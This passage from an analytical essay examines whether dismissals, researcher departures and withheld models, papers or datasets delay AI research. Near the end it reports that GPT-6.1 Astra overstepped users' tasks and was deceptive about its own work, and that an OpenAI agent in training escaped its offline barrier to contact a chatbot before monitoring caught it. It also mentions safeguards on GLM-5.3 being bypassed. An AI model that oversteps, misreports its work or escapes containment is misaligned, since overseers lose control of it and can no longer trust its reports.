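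WilmerHale worked for the board that had reinstated Altman, and OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings, so the firm's conclusion is weak evidence by itself. Toner's agreement on this point makes it stronger, because she had no reason to help the new board. Sutskever's year of deliberation also began long before the reported letter.

The letter may well have existed without causing the dismissal, though it could still have worsened the directors' distrust of Altman. Toner complained that they had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, which would have given them good reason to doubt what he told them about an alarming research result. No public evidence shows that the directors reasoned this way about Q*.

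Sutskever and Pachocki's roles were also in dispute. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of telling the two of them conflicting things about how the company would be run. The dispute was over who would manage OpenAI's research, and there is no sign that they disagreed about working on reasoning.

### If the dismissal had held

We can only infer what would have happened to the reasoning work if Altman had stayed out, and the delays below are rough guesses. The staff letter doesn't settle the question, because signing a threat to resign is easier than resigning, especially when nearly all your colleagues have signed too.

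If almost everyone had stayed at OpenAI, the reasoning team would have kept its code and its colleagues. Microsoft had also promised to keep supporting the company. But Pachocki and the other researchers who had resigned might not have returned, and investors might have hesitated, since the crisis had already put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt. These setbacks could have delayed the work by weeks or a few months.

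New leaders could have redirected the company, but the directors do not seem to have chosen Shear to do so, and he was willing to keep selling its products. More cautious leaders might have had a larger effect by finishing o1 but not releasing it. Rival laboratories would then not have seen the demonstration that probably persuaded them to spend heavily on reasoning. Nothing in the testimony suggests that the directors planned to withhold it.

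If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, their research would mainly have moved with them. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Nadella had promised Altman's new team the resources it needed. The researchers would still have had to rebuild their tools, and the two companies might have fought over who owned unpublished work. If the move had delayed the team by three months, o1 would have appeared in December 2024 instead of September. The delay to the field would have been shorter if another laboratory, without o1 to learn from, had released a similar model before then.

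This outcome would also have defeated the purpose of the nonprofit board, because the same people would have done the same research at a company where that board had no authority. Microsoft had little reason to change what they worked on, since it was hiring them to run an advanced research team, though it might have steered them towards its own products.

The team's breakup would probably have caused the longest delay, because the few dozen people who knew the method in detail would have gone to several employers. Those who joined Google or Anthropic would have had plenty of computing power but would have needed to repeat experiments with new colleagues. A delay of six months to a year seems plausible.

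However, the technique might then have spread faster. Several laboratories would have learned from their new employees that this kind of training was worth a large investment, rather than waiting for OpenAI to announce it. The groups might also have developed different versions, a mild redirection within the same line of research.

The merger with Anthropic could have changed more than any of these. Anthropic's leaders would have controlled the pace of work at two of the leading laboratories and had one fewer competitor. Sutskever opposed the idea but recalled the other directors being much more supportive. Even after a merger, many of the staff who wanted Altman back would presumably have gone to Microsoft.

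### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's research plans do not appear to have changed much. On 29 November, Altman told employees, "Our research roadmap is clear." He said that OpenAI had lost no employees and that Pachocki and the two other researchers had rejoined. He listed research and safety as his first priority and products as his second. A chief executive trying to reassure his staff would say this whatever his plans, but the release of o1 ten months later suggests the reasoning work continued without a long interruption.

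The dismissal did change the company's governance. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In March 2024 OpenAI added three directors with experience of running or advising large organisations and returned Altman to the board. The company also tightened its conflict-of-interest rules, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a board committee to oversee its mission.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified in 2026 that she had worried because the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She also said the company had become less focused on research and more focused on products during her years there. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. It disbanded Campbell's team later that year.

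Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI would have kept the safety teams if the old board had survived. Campbell described events that came one after another, which doesn't establish that the failed dismissal caused the closures. The push towards products was also older than the crisis. In September 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Murati had written in a memo to Altman that "in practice our approach is do-everything and do it fast". The dismissal may still have removed a check on that push, since directors who had cared a great deal about safety were gone and Altman's position was stronger.

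### How staff and partners can move the work

WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their authority, although it did not think Altman's conduct required them to dismiss him. That authority gave them control of the company, but not of its researchers, who could resign, or of Microsoft, which could hire them.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave much stronger. A researcher who quit alone would have lost access to colleagues and to a large supply of computing power, but Microsoft offered to replace both for everyone. Nadella testified that Microsoft had asked the board for clarity while also preparing to hire Altman and other staff, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Within three days of the dismissal, the directors had to choose between bringing Altman back and governing a company with almost no employees.

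Employees also had a financial reason to support Altman's return. The share sale would have valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and they stood to lose a great deal if it collapsed. It is impossible to tell how much this influenced them compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. Sutskever said he was not worried about his own shares at the time, and told the court that he had supported Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

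Toner's remark about the mission fits this account. A charity dedicated to safe AI could in principle decide that closing its company was better than keeping it open. But closing OpenAI would have stopped the research only if the researchers had nowhere else to do it, and by Sunday night they had an offer to work elsewhere.

### Would a better-prepared board have succeeded?

Part of the explanation may be that these particular directors handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. WilmerHale found that the directors gave important stakeholders no advance notice, did not carry out a full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond.

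The independent directors also failed to use the evidence they had. The employees complained in their letter that the board had never given them any written evidence for its allegations, yet the directors had Sutskever's 52-page memo. Shear threatened to resign unless they showed him proof of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, but she spent her two days as interim chief executive trying to bring Altman back. If the directors had secured her support beforehand and explained their decision to the staff, far fewer employees might have signed the letter.

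But the secrecy was partly deliberate. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". If a board consults widely before dismissing a powerful chief executive, he has time to organise against it, but if it consults nobody, it surprises the people whose support it needs. Better preparation would have reduced this problem but not removed it, and Microsoft could have made OpenAI's staff the same offer even if the board had been well prepared.

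Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had an obvious reason to blame incentives instead of their own mistakes. Both explanations are probably partly right, since poor communication made employees more willing to leave and a rich partner made leaving easy.

Altman's dismissal is also a poor guide to how staff would react to smaller decisions. Dismissing a popular chief executive turned almost the whole company against the board, whereas postponing one model affects fewer people and gives them less reason to resign. OpenAI's safety committee has since formally requested two delays, and neither is known to have caused a staff revolt. An order to abandon reasoning research altogether would have been harder to enforce, because the researchers whose work it stopped would have been the people best able to continue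 it elsewhere.

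## What happens to the work when leading researchers leave?

In 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together but did not. Researchers usually leave one at a time or in small groups, and because they choose when to go, the effects are hard to judge. If a project slows down after its leader resigns, her absence may have slowed it, or she may have resigned because it was already failing. Economists have avoided this problem by studying scientists who died suddenly or lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to their research.

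### When a leading scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied the coauthors of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. Each of these scientists had 47 coauthors on average. The economists compared the coauthors with similar scientists whose own eminent coauthor had lived. After the death, the coauthors' output, measured by publications with more weight given to frequently cited journals, fell by 5 to 8% and never recovered. The loss became clear only after three or four years, perhaps because the coauthors still had the dead scientist's last ideas to work on and existing grants to spend.

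Azoulay and colleagues tested several explanations for the coauthors' drop in output. The drop was no larger for coauthors who worked at the dead scientist's institution. It was also no larger when the scientist had sat on grant panels, so losing a well-connected patron probably wasn't the main reason. But the quarter of coauthors whose research topics were closest to the dead scientist's lost 12.2% of their output, and coauthors of the most heavily cited scientists also lost more than others. The economists concluded that the survivors had lost a source of ideas they couldn't replace.

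A field can recover from the loss of a leading researcher even if that researcher's coauthors publish less in it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined the deaths of 452 leading scientists between 1975 and 2003, some after long illnesses. They used the topics and wording of articles to define 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked, and compared them with about 31,000 subfields whose leading scientists had survived. Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected subfields, while everyone else published 8.6% more.

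Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so their decline reduced a subfield's output by roughly 2%, while the other scientists' gain increased it by nearly 8%. Total output rose by about 5%, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. These counts leave out the dead scientists' own papers, so they don't prove that a subfield replaced everything it had lost.

The new papers came mainly from people who had worked in other fields, drew on different literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited. These outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist on his own subject, not because he kept them out by controlling grants or journals. After his death, fewer of them arrived where his close colleagues still controlled funding or publication. Losing a leading scientist therefore redirected many subfields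 without making them less productive.

Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying their results to sciences in which a few very large teams do most of the work. Frontier AI is one such science. An ordinary grant is enough for a newcomer to enter a biomedical subfield, but not to train a frontier model.

### Scientists dismissed in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, to which most German professors belonged. By the end of 1934 the universities had dismissed 13.6% of their physicists, 13.1% of their chemists and 18.3% of their mathematicians.

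*Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) followed all the physicists and chemists who taught at Germany's 33 universities from 1925 to 1938. Scientists who lost colleagues in their own department published as much as those in departments that lost nobody. Losing a coauthor did reduce a scientist's output, by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry, but only if the two had written a paper together in the previous four years.

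The departments still suffered, because many of the dismissed scientists were their best researchers and most of the vacancies stayed open for years. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the dismissals with the wartime bombing of universities. Losing 10% of scientific talent caused a lasting drop in output of 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of buildings and equipment caused a temporary drop a quarter as large. AI companies may find equipment harder to replace than German universities did, because they depend so heavily on computing power.

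Deaths and dismissals are good evidence of what the colleagues left behind lose, but weaker evidence of what a field loses when someone resigns. A scientist who dies cannot continue the work, but many of those dismissed in Germany could. Aid organisations in Britain and the United States began looking for posts for them in 1933, and Waldinger's figures for Germany leave out what they did abroad. A researcher who resigns to join a better-equipped laboratory may achieve more there than before. Former coauthors may still lose nearly as much as if the researcher had died, because AI companies forbid their staff to discuss unpublished work with competitors.

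### The transformer's authors leave Google

In 2017 eight Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's language models. All eight had left Google by the end of 2023, mostly for start-ups. Google kept using transformers, including in its Gemini models. Competitors could use the technique without hiring the researchers. OpenAI released its first GPT model, a transformer, in June 2018, when most of the eight still worked at Google.

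Noam Shazeer, one of the eight, left in 2021 after Google decided not to release a chatbot he had developed, according to the Hindustan Times article *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. He co-founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public about two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had withheld its chatbot, but Shazeer built a similar product elsewhere within about a year.

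In 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI that brought back Shazeer and several of his team. He helped lead the development of Gemini, then left again in June 2026 to run OpenAI's research on model architecture, as Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* reported. The price suggests that Google thought he would be very hard to replace. But the money also paid for a licence and his colleagues, and a company may pay billions for someone just to keep him from working for a competitor.

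### The founding of Anthropic

OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a "handful" of colleagues. Amodei had helped build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and, with Ilya Sutskever, set the direction of the company's research. OpenAI expected the departing group's new project to focus less on products and more on research.

The OpenAI employees who left to found Anthropic took a lot of expertise with them. AI Business's *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* listed Tom Brown, the lead engineer of GPT-3, among Anthropic's early staff. It found only one publicly listed employee who had not come from OpenAI.

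Amodei explained his departure from OpenAI at the Council on Foreign Relations event *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. When models cost only $1,000 or $10,000 to train, he and his colleagues measured how they improved with more data and computing power, and predicted that the improvement would continue even when a model cost billions. He said OpenAI's leaders generally accepted this prediction, but he left because he thought they did not take its implications for safety seriously enough.

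Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, described the years since as almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a laboratory. He cited Anthropic's early investment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a set of written principles. Amodei has a stake in the comparison, and the two laboratories have also copied each other, so it is hard to say what either would have done alone.

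OpenAI kept developing large language models and finished training GPT-4 about 19 months after announcing Amodei's departure. Nobody knows whether it would have finished sooner if he had stayed. OpenAI also continued its safety research, hiring Jan Leike in January 2021 to lead work on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

"Relocation" therefore only partly describes what happened. The founders, who left OpenAI over safety, reproduced its main line of research at a second frontier laboratory while OpenAI continued it, and each company then raised its own money and hired its own staff. The departure may have sped up the research rather than delayed it, because a new competitor can bring forward the date of the first result.

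### Google's ethics team and OpenAI's superalignment team

Work that criticises or constrains an employer's own products is harder to move elsewhere. In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who led its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take the Google authors' names off it. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said she had been fired. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021.

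*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) appeared in March despite the dispute, and the controversy probably brought it many more readers. Gebru founded an independent institute that December with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face. Both could still criticise large models from outside, but they no longer had access to Google's unreleased systems or a chance to object before a launch. Google still had a responsible AI group under new leadership, but it had lost two of the people most willing to disagree with the company.

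OpenAI's superalignment team had trouble getting computing power well before its leaders resigned. The company created the team in July 2023 to study how to control superintelligence, and promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received anything close to this. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly rejected its requests for more chips. One source said the team didn't know whether it would get equal shares each year or most of the computing power in the fourth year.

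In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the team's shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said the shortage worsened after the attempt to dismiss Altman, and another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever, who led the team with Leike, took no part in directing it after the crisis, and nobody else on the team had enough influence to get it more chips.

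OpenAI disbanded the team after both leaders resigned in May 2024 and reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. According to Quartz, the company said its other research groups would absorb the work. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was developing than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. If OpenAI followed that plan, it also redirected its safety research.

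More people left over the summer. According to Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on long-term safety remained by August. He said some of those who stayed had found similar work on other teams.

Anthropic gained most from the departures over safety (Fortune, 2024). Leike said his new team there would study how weaker models can supervise stronger ones, the subject of the superalignment team's December paper. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic in August. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which disclosed little about its research when it began, so outsiders could not tell whether he was continuing the superalignment team's work.

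Much of the superalignment research thus moved elsewhere. But OpenAI had already delayed it by withholding computing power, and the resignations probably helped the work continue, because some of the researchers joined a company that wanted it. The delay might have been shorter if the researchers had left earlier.

### Yann LeCun's bet on world models

Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. He accepts that language models are useful for tasks such as programming, but told Wired that they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (quoted in The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*). He made the same case at a conference in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

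LeCun prefers world models, which learn how the physical world behaves so that they can predict the results of actions. He introduced his method, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), in 2022 while at Meta. Unlike a system that generates video, which tries to reproduce every detail of a scene, a JEPA model predicts only an abstract description, so it can ignore details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree.

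Meta had already committed heavily to language models by the time LeCun left. His new company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Much of the founding team came from Meta and its circle, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde*. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company would begin with fundamental research and could not release a product within three months the way an ordinary start-up might.

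LeCun's departure moved a line of research elsewhere and probably gave it more freedom. It has not yet redirected the field, since the leading companies still rely on language models. The early results are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that papers from LeCun's circle in late May strengthened the theoretical case for JEPA but also found current models brittle.

Other companies are investing in world models. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has raised about $1 billion. LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to attract investors. If he is right, the number of companies using the term will be a poor measure of any redirection of research.

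### How fast knowledge moves with people

Most of the leading American laboratories are in California, where the law makes it easy to change jobs. Since 1872 the state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements, which are contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor for a fixed time after leaving. Since 2024 it has also barred employers from trying to enforce ones that workers signed in other states. A researcher can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. She may not take files or reveal trade secrets, but she will still remember which experiments failed.

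Non-compete agreements slow this movement without stopping it. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when its legislature repealed a broader law. Using inventors in other states as a comparison, Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found in 2009 that the change reduced how often Michigan inventors switched employers by about 8%. The effect was larger for specialists in narrow technical fields, who had fewer employers to choose from.

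Britain allows non-compete agreements if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had bound some of its British staff to non-competes lasting six months or a year, while continuing to pay them. The delay could matter a great deal because the industry's leading companies are usually only a few months apart, and a technique that was secret when a researcher resigned may be public by the time she can start her next job.

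Some of what a departing researcher knows would still be valuable after a year under a non-compete agreement. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) observed that the most sought-after researchers can judge which ideas are worth pursuing, have run enormous experiments and can persuade other scientists to follow them. A year's wait makes little difference to any of these, so the agreement probably protects a particular result better than it protects a research direction.

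Pay encourages researchers to move. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. At least five of the 21 foundational contributors to o1 joined Meta that summer, including Jason Wei and Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratory. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers in April 2025, but by May 2026 the company had nearly caught up with the other leading American companies. The recruits may have helped, but Meta also had enormous computing power and could read DeepSeek's published method, so it is impossible to say how much they contributed.

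SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment data, found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to do the reverse. Between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic was hiring quickly at the time, which would raise both ratios even if people at all three companies were equally content. Anthropic had also kept 80% of its employees two years after they joined, compared with 67% at OpenAI.

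In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Shazeer had announced his move to OpenAI two days earlier. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that might rise sharply once the companies went public, whereas Google was already public. It added that top researchers also consider how much computing power they will get and whether they trust a company's leaders.

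Computing power also limits where a group can go. Anthropic's founders raised $124 million in 2021, less than 2% of what the company spent on computing in 2025. Researchers who want to keep working on frontier language models now have few options besides another large laboratory or a start-up with very rich backers. LeCun's billion dollars can fund an alternative approach for some time, but it would not pay for many of the largest language-model training runs.

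### Has a line of work ever ended this way?

None of the well-known AI departures clearly ended a line of research, though that might be because of which cases become famous. People notice when a departing scientist raises a billion dollars or joins a prominent competitor. If someone leaves a small project and nobody continues it, there may be no announcement.

OpenAI may provide some examples. During a reorganisation, it wound down several projects that did not involve language models, according to TechBriefly (2026). Managers had refused or reduced funding for such projects. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that OpenAI remained committed to long-term foundational research. Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research, resigned in January 2026 to explore work that was "hard to do at OpenAI", as quoted in Inshorts' *OpenAI's RL VP quits to do research*. OpenAI has not published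 a list of the abandoned projects, so outsiders can't check whether anyone resumed them.

The biomedical evidence is stronger. After a leading scientist died, former collaborators published less in the subfield for years, and newcomers brought their own ideas. Some of the dead scientist's projects probably ended even where the subfield grew. The same could happen in AI to an idea that only one small group understands or believes in. It is much less likely to happen to a technique that several laboratories already use, such as training models to reason.

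Work can also resume when the person who leaves had used control of the budget to stop it. John Pierce cut off speech recognition research at Bell Labs in 1969, and it resumed after he retired.

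## Does withholding a model, paper or dataset hold others back?

A laboratory can keep a finished model to itself, withhold a paper or take down a dataset, though it can't make departing researchers forget what they know. How much such a decision holds other groups back depends on how easily they can build or find a substitute.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. The company published a paper about the model and released a version about a twelfth of the size, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) attributes this decision to the company's fear that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misleading news, spam and abusive posts.

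OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish the result, but it hoped that few would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss the consequences. It then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Four research groups could study the larger models before their public release, under contract. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarises the terms, which required partners to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it and allowed OpenAI to block publication on safety grounds.

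Other laboratories kept working in the meantime. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size model. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as OpenAI's. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

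Later that month two master's students at Brown University published their own replica of GPT-2, although neither had worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) describes how they adapted the code of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. To replace the missing dataset, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, as OpenAI had done. Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google donated the computing time. The replica's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was close to GPT-2's on most test datasets. The students argued that releasing it would help people detect machine-written text, because such models were the best tool available for doing so.

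OpenAI withheld its full model for nine months, but anyone could download a comparable one after six. Academics had to wait to study a model of that size, which may have slowed some of their work. The groups building larger models do not seem to have slowed down.

Solaiman and colleagues found hardly any misuse during GPT-2's staged release. That could mean the precaution worked, or that the model was never much use to spammers, who would still have needed people to check its output. The OpenAI team expected the delay to hinder mainly people with low or moderate skills, since a government could train its own model in secret. The team also concluded that secrecy would no longer protect anyone, because OpenAI had already described the method.

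Cost also quickly became less of an obstacle. By May 2024, training the smallest GPT-2 from scratch took 90 minutes and cost $20 (Willison, 2024). That July, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained the full-size model for $672.

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and, as with GPT-2, published a detailed paper, but it never released the model's parameters. Meta offered researchers a downloadable model of the same size two years later. Secrecy explains little of that gap, because the method was public and several companies trained models as large or larger in the meantime. DeepMind had one, Gopher, by about the end of 2020 but did not announce it for a year. Training such a model cost millions of dollars, and most of the companies that could afford to train one chose not to release its parameters.

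Image generators were cheaper to train. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and kept its parameters private, but the start-up Stability AI released a comparable system, Stable Diffusion, in August. Stability AI had planned to release it in stages, starting with a hosted version. Somebody leaked the parameters 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Claude Mythos and GLM-5.3

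In 2026 Anthropic restricted a more dangerous model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The company had models of this class in February and announced Mythos Preview in April. Only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use such models until June, when Anthropic had stronger safeguards and opened access to the public.

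In October Amodei told a critic, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) includes the remark in a list of nine decisions that Amodei said had hurt Anthropic commercially. Amodei gave no figure, and given the list's purpose, he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. Anthropic mostly gave up time in which it could have sold a better model than anyone else's.

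Anthropic did not have to give up any research time, since its own staff could keep using the model it withheld. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. METR attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI itself, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If so, withholding a strong model may widen its owner's research lead even while it narrows the product lead.

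Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview did not keep OpenAI from reaching a similar level of hacking ability. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made exceptionally large jumps in that ability in April. OpenAI must have trained GPT-5.5 before it could have learned much from Anthropic's announcement.

The Chinese company Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model in August, about six months after Anthropic first had Mythos. Z.ai considered the model so capable at hacking that it delayed releasing the parameters by two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The two models performed almost equally well on a set of vulnerabilities in Google Chrome. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's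 *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on a broader index of hacking ability. In May, Epoch had measured an average lag of four months for general ability. This difference is weak evidence that Anthropic's restraint held Z.ai back, although Z.ai could not easily have distilled a model that only a few partners could use. The gap in hacking was already wide before Anthropic restricted Mythos, and on AISI's figures it was shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for older open-weight models, and four to seven for GLM-5.2, which came out in June. The gap might have shrunk faster if Mythos had gone on sale in February, although there is no way to test this.

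The months of restricted access were useful even if they slowed no other laboratory. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. That head start mattered more once GLM-5.3 was released, because Fasano and colleagues bypassed the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64–100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

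Finding a flaw early protects people only if the repair reaches them in time. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. The useful part of a delay is therefore defenders' head start over attackers, minus the time it takes to repair and update the software.

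### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in late September. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The model sometimes went beyond the user's task without asking permission, and it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and respect for the model's limits.

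Cancelling GPT-6.1 did not end the work behind it. OpenAI hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. In mid-November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Customers waited perhaps six weeks longer for an improved model. Competitors lost little, because GPT-6.1 was a modest improvement on a model they could already examine.

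A separate decision that month did interrupt research. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around the barrier that should have kept it offline and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it added precautions. The model involved was not GPT-6.1 Astra. News coverage often reported the two decisions together, but only the suspension could have delayed OpenAI's next research result.

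### Unpublished papers

Releasing a model lets people use a capability, while publishing a paper shows competitors how to create it. OpenAI published the papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 but withheld the models. Companies now often sell access to a model but keep the method secret.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. The company would hold "strategic" papers about generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Some researchers told the newspaper that managers were reluctant to publish results that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

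A leading American company's advantage over the others usually lasts about six months or less, so a six-month rule of this kind could in principle preserve most of a lead. No one has measured whether it does, and the indirect evidence is weak. The best models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within a few points of each other in May 2026, a year after the report, but they might have been even closer under the old rules. One company's silence may also achieve little, because a technique becomes public as soon as any of its discoverers describes it, as DeepSeek did with its reasoning method.

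The publishing restrictions could also backfire, because a researcher who moves to a competitor in order to publish can spread more knowledge than the unpublished paper contained. Scientists build their careers on publications, and former staff told the Financial Times that the restrictions had contributed to some departures.

AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, is a clearer test of partial withholding. DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 but left out the code, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. The start-up Chai Discovery released a model of roughly similar accuracy in September, so withholding the code had protected AlphaFold 3 for about four months. Academics had needed about seven months to imitate AlphaFold 2, for which they had neither the code nor a full description. In November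 DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code for academic use, and researchers at MIT published their own version, Boltz-1.

### Withdrawn datasets

Published data is harder to take back than a model on a company's own servers, because people already have copies. In 2019 Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, and Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, surveillance video of people walking across its campus. Researchers had used both to build systems that recognise faces or follow individuals from one camera to another, often without the subjects' knowledge.

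*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, 2021) analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild. It found that researchers had continued to use the withdrawn data. Copies remained online, and other groups had made cleaned or relabelled versions with their own names and websites. Some people downloaded models already trained on the photographs, so they never needed the photographs themselves. The owners had also said little about why they withdrew the data, which left users unsure whether they should stop.

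The withdrawals came too late to delay the research much. Peng and his coauthors recommended that creators manage a dataset throughout its life, for example by restricting in advance what others may derive from it. But they studied datasets that had been freely available for years. An owner who restricts access from the start may have more influence.

The company Celera raced a public project to sequence the human genome, and in 2001 it restricted how others could use and share its data. The public project had sequenced the same genes by 2003, so the restrictions lasted two years at most. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001 with genes that were already public. She found that Celera's genes later attracted 20–30% less research and product development, and that the difference persisted long after the restrictions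 ended.

Celera's short restriction apparently redirected some research for years, perhaps because scientists who started on freely available genes had no reason to switch. OpenAI could not have had this effect by withholding GPT-2's dataset, because two students could collect nearly the same web pages themselves. A company that holds records nobody else can gather, such as its customers' conversations with a model, is in a position more like Celera's.

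### The unilateralist's curse

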